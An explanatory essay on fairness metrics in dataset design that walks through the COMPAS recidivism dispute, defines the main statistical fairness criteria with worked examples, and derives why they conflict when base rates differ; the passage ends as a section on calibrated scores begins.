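# Fairness metrics in dataset design: which criteria are chosen, what values they carry, and who decides

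## What goes into a dataset and how its fairness is measured

Computer systems that predict what people will do, such as repay a loan or commit another crime, learn from datasets of past cases. Each row in such a dataset describes one person. Most columns hold facts about that person, and one holds the label, which is the value recorded as the right answer (for example, whether the person repaid the loan). People use datasets to train predictive models and to test them. If the records misrepresent a group, a model trained on them will tend to misjudge that group, and a test that uses them may not reveal the misjudgment.

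Researchers look for such problems using fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how a dataset or model treats two or more groups. For instance, a metric might compare how often a model wrongly flags women with how often it wrongly flags men. There are many of these metrics, and people using two different ones can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. So when someone calls a dataset fair, it makes sense to ask which metric they used and who chose it.

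### The decisions behind a dataset

In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 curators (people who design, collect and maintain datasets) who had worked on image or text data with fairness in mind. They divide the curators' work into five phases: requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. For a dataset meant for prediction, these phases involve roughly seven decisions, each of which can include a judgement about fairness.

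1. Curators settle the purpose of the dataset, and with it which mistakes will hurt people: a wrong flag costs far more in a bail hearing than in an advertising campaign.
2. They choose the label, which often stands in for something nobody can observe directly (arrests for crimes, say) and may fit one group better than another.
3. They choose whose records to collect, and a group with only a handful of records will have error rates too uncertain to compare.
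4. They choose which group attributes to record and in what categories, so that a two-value gender column, common in medical data, hides everyone whom neither value fits.
5. Where people assign labels by hand, curators pick the annotators and a rule for settling disagreements, and a majority vote drops the minority's reading.
6. They set some records aside as a test set, and any fairness figure they report from it covers only the people in it.
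7. They release the dataset or keep it closed, and so settle who can check it and who can put it to uses it doesn't suit.

Few of these feel like choices of a fairness metric at the time, but they limit what anyone can measure later. Nobody can compute an error rate by ethnicity, for example, if the dataset doesn't record ethnicity. Routine cleaning also involves decisions that matter, such as whether to drop rows with missing values or fill them in, and whether to merge several ethnic groups into a single "minority". *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such seemingly minor choices changed the fairness results significantly. In the paper's own experiments, which trained 5,440 models on 136 combinations of a dataset and a group attribute, no single technique for reducing unfairness consistently beat the others, and the ranking depended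 on the data.

### Four counts and five rates

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no prediction about each person, and the dataset holds a yes-or-no label for each person too. "Positive" means that the predicted event happens, whether or not it is good news. In a bail setting, a positive label means that the person reoffended. Everyone then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Label positive | Label negative |
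|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Model does not flag the person | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Let N be everyone in the group, so that N = TP + FP + FN + TN. Five rates follow from the counts:

| Rate | Formula | Share of whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | everyone in the group |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | people with a negative label |
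| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | people with a positive label |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | people the model flags |
| False positive share | FP / N | everyone in the group |

The definitions of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value used here match those in Hedden's (2021) philosophical survey of the field, *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. The false positive rate and the false positive share count the same wrongly flagged people and differ only in the denominator.

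The choice of denominator depends a good deal on a person's role. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags. A judge reading a flagged file wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 these two points of view clashed over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending. The score is based on a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, family, work, housing and drug use but doesn't ask about race. Officials in many parts of the United States consult it on bail, sentencing and parole. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) charged in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, that COMPAS was biased against Black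 people.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters built a dataset to test the scores, which involved most of the decisions above. They obtained scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS at that stage. They used a new arrest within two years as the label, following the user guide of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They used the sheriff's categories for race. They matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 per cent of the 400 cases they checked.

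ProPublica also had to choose a cut-off, because false positives can only be counted once scores are divided into yes and no. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are grouped into low, medium and high bands. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. It published the counts below for 7,214 people followed for two years. Dividing these counts gives the base rates and false positive shares.

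| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive share | 21.8% | 14.2% |

ProPublica based its case on two error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, and among those who were rearrested, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black ones.

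Northpointe replied that the positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, was about equal for both groups. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, their reply to ProPublica, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached the same conclusion using different measures. They compared rearrest rates in each score band for the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. The rates for white and Black defendants were 29 and 35 per cent in the low band, 53 and 56 per cent in the medium band, and 73 and 75 per cent in the high band. They also computed the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, and got 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. They found no bias because a given score meant roughly the same thing whatever the person's race.

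ProPublica and its critics largely agreed on the numbers. When Flores and colleagues recomputed the false positive rates on a slightly smaller sample, they got 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants, reproducing ProPublica's finding. They objected that the picture changes if only the high-risk band counts as a flag, which lowers the rates to 14 and 5 per cent. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica treats the same change of cut-off as making the disparity starker. The gap shrinks from 20 to 9 percentage points, but the ratio grows from about two to one to nearly three to one. Even after both sides have settled on a rate, somebody still has to decide whether to compare the groups by difference or by ratio.

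Flores and colleagues raised a weaker objection. They argued that COMPAS's reoffending scales were designed for people on probation or parole, so testing them on pretrial defendants was "sufficient grounds to discredit" ProPublica's investigation. The concern about the sample is fair, but their own reanalysis used the same pretrial defendants to clear the tool. ProPublica also made an error. Its response to Northpointe states that white defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but the rates in its own table are 59 per cent for white defendants and 63 per cent for Black defendants. ProPublica had inferred the claim from the likelihood ratio, which doesn't take the base rate of reoffending into account.

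These rates are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as a share of the people the algorithm flags, but that share is the false discovery rate, or one minus the positive predictive value. In the COMPAS data, the false discovery rate is 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, so a reader who used the entry's description would find a small disparity in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica found.

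### What one sampling rule changed

Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by COMPAS screening date in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* and noticed a mistake that both camps had missed. ProPublica had meant to keep only people with two full years of follow-up. It correctly dropped people screened too recently if they had not been rearrested, but it kept those who had. As a result, the dataset included 998 rearrested people who should have been excluded.

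Removing them lowers the base rate from 51 to 43 per cent for Black defendants and from 39 to 30 per cent for white defendants. Positive predictive value also falls, from 63 to 55 per cent and from 59 to 49 per cent respectively. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested, and the mistake affected none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the surplus people had scores much like those of the other rearrested people. The mistake therefore distorted the measure that Northpointe relied on but left ProPublica's main finding intact. A different mistake, such as omitting some of the people who were not rearrested, could have done the reverse.

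### Why the case shaped the field

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the COMPAS controversy with jumpstarting the literature on algorithmic fairness. It had this effect partly because two competent analyses of one dataset had reached opposite verdicts. Within months, researchers had asked whether any tool could satisfy both sides. By December, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* was reporting that none could, given how the scores work. A recent textbook, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), still opens its account of fairness with the Broward County figures. It judges that both parties were right because they had measured different things, which cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ.

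The other part of the reason is that ProPublica put its data online. Barenstein thought it had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, and in 2025 Simson and colleagues still counted it among the few standard benchmarks that researchers rely on too heavily despite their known flaws. Reporters assembled the data to audit one tool in one county, but researchers now use it to test fairness methods in general.

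That history also causes confusion about what the file is. Northpointe did not build COMPAS from ProPublica's file, and the development data for COMPAS are not public. The file can therefore show how the scores performed in Broward County, but not how much bias COMPAS added to its development data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) nonetheless calls the file the COMPAS training dataset and sets out to separate the bias in the data from the bias that the model adds.

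### Metric, criterion, fairness

The COMPAS argument is hard to follow without distinguishing metrics, criteria and fairness itself. A metric is a number, such as the 21-percentage-point gap between the two false positive rates. A criterion is a requirement on that number, for instance that the gap be zero or close to it. Fairness is the moral notion the criterion is supposed to serve. Researchers often call their criteria "definitions of fairness". Hedden thinks this can't be strictly right and reads them more charitably as proposed necessary conditions. A system that fails a genuine necessary condition is unfair, but a system that passes may still be unfair for some other reason.

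Calling a measured difference unfair requires an argument about why the difference matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the example of left-handedness in their textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*. If one employer turned away left-handed applicants, we might find it merely arbitrary, but the same disparity would start to look like discrimination if left-handed people lost out on opportunities across society.

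People who build these systems don't always distinguish the levels. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, found that a minority of practitioners equated fairness with a model's overall accuracy. That definition would miss a disparity in COMPAS. By ProPublica's count, its predictions were right for 64 per cent of Black defendants and 67 per cent of white defendants, but the kinds of mistake it made were very different for the two groups.

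Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in The Washington Post (2016) that the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe came down to "a subtle ethical question" about what fair means, which seems right. Flores and colleagues could reproduce the gap in false positive rates and still deny that it was evidence of bias, because they did not accept that those rates should be equal. ProPublica's charge depends on the premise that people who will not reoffend should have the same chance of a low score whatever their race, which may well be true but can't be established from the error rates alone.

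## The main fairness criteria and what each assumes people are owed

Many accounts of fairness start from the principle that like cases should be treated alike, but somebody has to decide which people count as alike and what they should get. The principle can't settle the COMPAS dispute because both sides can appeal to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it could mean that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

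*Fair equality of chances* provides a template for fairness criteria. People who are equal in J, the thing that justifies a benefit, should have the same expectation of U, the benefit itself, whatever their group. If J is the label and U is the decision, the template gives equalised odds (under certain conditions). Swapping the two gives predictive parity.

### Comparing groups

Most of the group criteria date from the decade or so after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began asking whether school and employment tests discriminated by race. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how this work flourished and then largely stopped by the end of the 1970s because nobody could say when one criterion was preferable to another. Computer scientists arrived at the same formulas decades later. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*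 lists eleven criteria, three for risk scores and eight for yes-no predictions.

The differences between the criteria are easiest to see in an invented example, in which a model flags people in two groups of 1,000 with different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Positive label | 500 | 200 | |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 | |
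| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 | |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | Demographic parity |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | Equalised odds (with the next row) |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | Equal opportunity |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity |
| False positive share | 10% | 4% | Equal false positive share |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

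P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

The example fails demographic parity because the rates for the two groups are 50 and 20 per cent. The psychologist Darlington briefly described a version of this criterion in 1971, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) cites a 2009 paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy for the machine learning version. The criterion compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other and ignores the labels, so it assumes that the groups are, on average, equally deserving.

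The best reason for ignoring the labels is that they may reflect past injustice. Weerts's online chapter *Philosophy* describes two ways this can happen. The records may be wrong, as when a health system uses the cost of care to measure the need for it and so underestimates the needs of badly insured patients. Or they may accurately record the effects of unfairness, as when stereotypes have steered women away from data science. If the groups would have had equal rates of need or talent without the injustice, a fair system would seem to select them at equal rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates a suitable criterion for hiring and admissions but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

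Demographic parity does not govern who gets picked within each group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, imagine a firm that satisfies the criterion but deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to justify rejecting the group later. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that poor selection within a group can occur without malice, since a model with little training data on a minority may choose well in the majority and badly in the minority. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model whose opposite biases cancel out. It favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the selection rates match even though the model applies different logic to each group.

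Equal false positive share also compares whole groups, but it counts only the mistaken flags:

P(flag and negative label | group A) = P(flag and negative label | group B)

The example also fails to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. The share is 10 per cent in group A and 4 per cent in the other group. Hedden's eleven criteria don't include this one. The nearest is equal overall error rates, which also counts the people the model misses. Equalising false positive shares assumes that members of each group are owed an equal risk of a mistaken flag, measured before anyone knows their labels. The criterion makes most sense when a community bears the mistakes together. If inspectors wrongly visit one household in ten, a neighbourhood may lose trust in them however many of their other visits were justified. But the measure can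 hide very harsh treatment. In a group of 1,000 with 900 positive labels, a model could flag all 100 of the remaining people and still have a false positive share of 10 per cent, the same as group A.

Equalised odds avoids that problem by comparing only people with the same label:

P(flag | group A, label y) = P(flag | group B, label y), for both positive and negative y

Equalised odds assumes that people with the same outcome are owed the same chance of being flagged. Petersen and Novick considered this criterion in 1976, and Hardt and colleagues introduced it to machine learning forty years later. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give the natural reason for it, which is that if people with negative labels get higher scores in one group than in the other, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".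 Hardt and colleagues also give a practical reason. A company whose model works well only for the majority can't satisfy equalised odds without changing the model, so it has an incentive to collect data that predict better for everyone else.

In the example, the false negative rates match but the false positive rates don't, so equalised odds isn't met. A model that meets the criterion may still have inherited unfairness from its labels. According to *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, equalised odds is liable to miss unfairness when a protected attribute causes people's qualifications. If schools taught girls less mathematics, a model could treat qualified girls and qualified boys identically and meet the criterion, although far fewer girls had the chance to qualify.

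Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalised odds that concerns positive labels:

P(flag | group A, positive) = P(flag | group B, positive)

The psychologist Cole proposed this criterion in 1973. It is the same as requiring equal false negative rates, so the example passes. Hardt and colleagues were considering cases where a positive label is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and being flagged means getting the loan. People who would repay are then owed an equal chance of borrowing, but the criterion requires nothing for people who would default.

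This reasoning depends on which outcome the dataset codes as positive. In the COMPAS data a positive label means rearrest, so equal false negative rates would give people who are later rearrested the same chance of a low score in every group, and few people would call that opportunity. Applying the original idea to bail would require equalising false positive rates instead.

Predictive parity starts from the flag and asks about the label:

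P(positive | group A, flag) = P(positive | group B, flag)

Linn introduced this criterion in 1973 without advocating it, and Northpointe relied on it to defend COMPAS. It compares flagged people across groups and assumes they are owed equally good evidence behind their flags. If a flag were less reliable for one group, a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race. The example meets this criterion, since 80 per cent of the flags are correct in both groups.

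Calibration within groups makes a similar demand of every possible score:

P(positive | group A, score s) = P(positive | group B, score s) = s

Calibration requires that if a model gives some people a 30 per cent risk, 30 per cent of them turn out positive in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues' rationale is that scores should mean what they are said to mean. Chouldechova uses a weaker version that requires the rates to match across groups but not to equal the score. Only the weaker version can apply directly to COMPAS, because COMPAS scores are not probabilities.

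An early version of calibration dates to the 1960s, when Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for some group. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, later and larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. This is a calibration failure even though the predictions favor those students.

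Neither calibration nor predictive parity guarantees the other, though the two are easy to confuse. If flag and no flag are the only two scores in the example, predictive parity holds because flagged people turn out positive at the same rate in both groups. Calibration fails because 20 per cent of unflagged people are positive in group A (100 of 500), but only 5 per cent in group B (40 of 800). A calibrated model can also fail predictive parity. For example, a calibrated model might flag everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9. In a group with 300 people at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, 82.5 per cent of the flags would be correct, compared with 67.5 per cent in a group with 100 people at 0.9 and 300 at 0.6.

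Weerts notes that machine learning often produces equal calibration even when no one has set it as a goal. A team that never discusses fairness may therefore adopt this criterion by default.

### When a flag is good news

The table doesn't show whether people want to be flagged. Suppose the model selects people for tax inspection and a positive label means the person has underpaid. An honest taxpayer in group A has a 20 per cent chance of being inspected, against 5 per cent in group B. Honest members of group A therefore have much the same complaint that ProPublica made on behalf of Black defendants. The equal false negative rates don't address this complaint, since they show only that people who underpaid escape inspection equally often in both groups.

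Now suppose that a school uses the model to offer free tutoring, and that a positive label means the pupil would fail an exam without it. The numbers stay the same, but a false positive is now a pupil who gets a free place without needing one, and group A gets more of these. Only the pupils in group B who would have passed anyway could complain about the false positive rates, and their complaint is rather weak because they missed out on help they didn't need. The serious mistake is to miss a pupil who then fails, and this happens equally often in both groups. Equal opportunity therefore seems the more important test for tutoring, while equal false positive rates, which equalised odds also requires, seem more important for inspections.

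The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to the legal scholar Mayson and the philosopher Grant. In its example, officials use COMPAS to offer beneficial services instead of to decide who stays in prison, and the extra false positives for Black inmates no longer seem unfair to them. Chouldechova mentions a similar real tool, the US federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring something closer to a benefit. Mayson (2018), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever possible.

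Curators face the same problem when other people reuse their data. Until somebody decides what will happen to the people a model flags, readers can't tell from a false positive rate published with the dataset which group has grounds for complaint.

### Comparing individuals

A group criterion can hold on average while particular people get arbitrary treatment. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for any two people who are similar for the purpose at hand. For a yes-no decision, their condition amounts to this:

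|P(flag for x) − P(flag for y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them on a scale from 0 (alike in every relevant way) to 1. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of approval, the other must have a chance between 60 and 80 per cent. The condition rules out most sharp cut-offs. A pass mark of 50 fails a pupil who scores 49 and passes one who scores 50, so if those pupils count as close, the school needs something like a lottery for scores near the pass mark.

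Individual fairness assumes that each person is owed treatment that differs from anyone else's by no more than the two of them differ. No one can then lose out to a near-identical rival, whatever groups they belong to. The criterion requires a measure of how different two people are, and Dwork and colleagues call finding one among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

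In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object that individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly, has little moral content beyond consistency. An employer could define similar applicants as those who would accept similarly low pay, and still treat them consistently. The applicants might instead define similarity by how much they need the job, and individual fairness doesn't settle which definition is right.

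Individual fairness, the requirement that similar people be treated similarly, doesn't guarantee demographic parity when the groups differ on average. Where parity matters, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring it as well, while keeping the individual condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. They also suggest changing the distances used to measure how similar people are, so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as close to the strongest members of the other. The justification would be that the original distances failed to reflect potential that people had no chance to develop.

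Counterfactual fairness compares each person with a hypothetical version of themselves. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that the prediction have the same probability in the actual world and in one where the person had belonged to a different group:

P(flag, had the group been A | the person's actual record) = P(flag, had the group been B | the person's actual record)

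Working this out requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what causes what. The analyst uses the person's record to infer unobserved background facts, changes the person's group in the model, and then recalculates everything that group membership affects, including the prediction. The criterion assumes that people are owed a result that does not depend on their group, either directly or through its effects on their lives.

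Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour and ignores race will overcharge this group. If it includes race in a simple linear model, it can correct for the group's preference and use colour only as evidence of aggression.

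The example also shows why changing only the group column in a record isn't enough. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a variant, the Unfairness Score, that does roughly this and counts how many predictions change. The insurer that ignores race would get a perfect result because its model never reads that column.

Counterfactual fairness can detect injustice that has already shaped the label, but it requires many assumptions. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. Some philosophers doubt that the comparison makes sense at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that being male may partly consist in being someone whom society steers towards subjects like mathematics. If so,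 it may be impossible to change a person's sex in the model while keeping the rest of the person fixed.

Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. The simplest way to satisfy it is to predict only from facts that group membership doesn't cause. If nothing else links those facts to the group, they will be equally common in both groups, so the model will flag both groups at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* treats the two criteria as much the same, which *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes. A decision rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose half of each group are careful borrowers, and a lender approves the careful ones in group A and the careless ones in group B. Approval rates are equal, but every applicant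 would have got the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a model makes no mistakes. In the two-group example, it flags only the people with positive labels, 500 in group A and 200 in group B. It satisfies equalised odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal false positive share, and it is calibrated if it gives everyone a score of 0 or 1. But it fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points. To pass while flagging half of group A, it would have to flag 300 people in group B who have negative labels.

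Hedden, like Hardt and colleagues, counts this against demographic parity. The objection seems decisive for tax inspections, provided the labels are right, because nobody would benefit if inspectors also visited 300 honest taxpayers. It is weaker when discrimination produced the label. Kusner and colleagues consider loan applicants who default more often because prejudiced employers wouldn't hire them. A perfect predictor of default carries the effects of that prejudice into lending decisions and violates counterfactual fairness.

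Even then, forcing the rates to be equal may not help. Weerts imagines a disease that is equally common in two groups but more often goes unnoticed in one of them, because its members tend to have no symptoms. Demographic parity correctly implies that doctors should be treating more people in that group, but it doesn't identify which people have the disease. If doctors chose the additional patients at random, they would put healthy people through an invasive treatment.

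Airport screening poses a problem for predictive parity. All passengers put their bags through the scanner, although some are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia, drawing on the philosopher Schauer, observes that people see this equal treatment as the embodiment of fairness, while extra checks for high-risk passengers may seem unfair. If being screened counts as a flag, the policy satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, because every passenger is flagged. But if 2 in 100,000 passengers in one group carry a forbidden item and 1 in 100,000 in another, a flag is twice as likely to be correct in the first group, so predictive parity fails.

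A defender of predictive parity could reply that the criterion applies only to predictions, and the airport isn't making any. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why it is fair to forgo prediction here. Part of the explanation must be that a bag check is a small burden on each passenger. Detaining every defendant before trial would also treat unequal risks alike, and few people would call that fair.

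## Why the criteria cannot all be met at once

In the two-group example, the model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity, equalised odds and equal false positive share. When the base rates differ, as they do in this example, no model that flags anyone can satisfy all five criteria, however much data its designers collect. This can be proved with a few lines of arithmetic.

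### One equation for three rates

Chouldechova derived an equation that connects a group's base rate (p) with its false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV). Take a group of N people. It contains pN people with positive labels, and the model rightly flags all of them except the share it misses:

right flags = pN × (1 − FNR)

If 80 per cent of flags are correct, the model makes one wrong flag for every four right ones. In general, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one:

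wrong flags = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people with negative labels gives the false positive rate. N cancels, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, with a base rate of 50 per cent, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. For group B, with a base rate of 20 per cent, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. The groups have the same PPV and FNR, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), the number of positives per negative. Group A has more positives, so it gets more correct flags and, at the same PPV, more wrong ones. It also has fewer negatives, which raises its false positive rate further.

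Designers who want equal false positive rates have to give up something else. They could raise group B's rate to 20 per cent by flagging another 120 people with negative labels. Group B would then have 160 correct flags and 160 incorrect ones, and its PPV would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. They could instead lower group A's rate to 5 per cent by flagging fewer people in that group at the same PPV, but the model would then find only 100 of the group's 500 positives. Or they could improve the model's predictions for group A so that it made 400 correct flags, as before, but only 25 incorrect ones. This would not harm anyone with a negative label, but it would break predictive parity, because group A's PPV would rise to 94 per cent while group B's stayed at 80.

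Much of the gap in COMPAS false positive rates follows from the difference in base rates. If white defendants in ProPublica's data had had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, then with base rates of 39 and 51 per cent, the equation gives a false positive rate of 27 per cent for white defendants, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the disparity. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off from 4 upwards, but that its error rates were unequal across the whole range.

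There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups, and all three rates can match. They can also match if the model never flags anyone wrongly, since PPV is then 100 per cent and FPR is zero in both groups. This second exception includes models that miss some positives, although researchers usually describe it as perfect prediction. For example, a model that found 80 per cent of the positives in each group and flagged nobody else would satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

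### The same conflict in risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without a cut-off. Their criteria are calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions. People with positive labels must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with negative labels. The balance conditions are roughly equivalent to equalised odds, but apply to scores instead of flags.

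Let x be the average score of a group's positives and y the average score of its negatives. Since a share p of the group is positive, the average score of the whole group is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration fixes this average. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, which is also how many of them are positive. The same goes for every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of positives, and the average must be p:

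px + (1 − p)y = p

This rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and y. If p differs between the groups, the right-hand side can be the same for both only when 1 − x is zero, so x = 1 and y = 0. Scores can't go above 1 or below 0, so every positive must score exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

If, for instance, the base rates are 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B, and positives have an average score of 0.8 in both groups, calibration requires negatives to average 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. If the base rates were equal, a model could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the shared base rate as their score, but the scores would not distinguish one person from another.

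The proof holds regardless of how anyone arrived at the scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. However, the p in the proof is the base rate recorded in the labels, so a dataset whose labels exaggerate the difference between two groups will also exaggerate the conflict between the criteria.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

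A model flags some of the positives and some of the negatives in a group. If TPR is the true positive rate, or one minus the false negative rate, then

share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so the shares flagged differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). If the model in the example flagged 80 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives in both groups, it would flag 50 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B. This 18-point difference is the 30-point gap in base rates multiplied by 0.6. The difference disappears only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model flags positives and negatives at the same rate and is useless.

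Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young workers. In both groups, the bank preselects 30 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who wouldn't. This satisfies both criteria but is no better than choosing applicants at random. They advise comparing the groups' base rates before enforcing demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use because it doesn't need labels.

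Demographic parity also limits accuracy. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite a result by Zhao and Gordon that under demographic parity the overall error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Suppose 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other are positive. A model that flags 20 per cent of each group must miss positives who make up at least 30 per cent of the first group, and one that flags 50 per cent of each must wrongly flag at least 30 per cent of the second. Flagging any share in between splits the errors between the groups.

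### Three criteria that fit together

Some criteria are compatible even when base rates differ. Suppose the model flags 200 people in each group and gets 120 of them right:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive label | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
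| False positive share | 8% | 8% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 76% | 40% |

The model satisfies demographic parity, predictive parity and equal false positive share. The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by (1 − PPV), so two groups that match on the share flagged and on PPV must also match on the false positive share. The base rate only sets a limit, since the model can't correctly flag more people in group B than the 200 who are positive.

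This puts group A at a disadvantage whether being flagged helps or harms a person. If the model is used to offer tutoring, a pupil in group A who would otherwise fail has a 24 per cent chance of getting a place, compared with 60 per cent in group B. If it is used to select people for tax inspection, an honest person in group A has a 16 per cent chance of a visit, compared with 10 per cent in group B.

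*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration. The table is consistent with this result because its model isn't calibrated. Among the people the model doesn't flag, 47.5 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B are positive.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

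People often overstate these results by saying that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible. The two conflict when both apply to the same output, but many systems produce a score and then a decision based on it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that the scores can be calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates.

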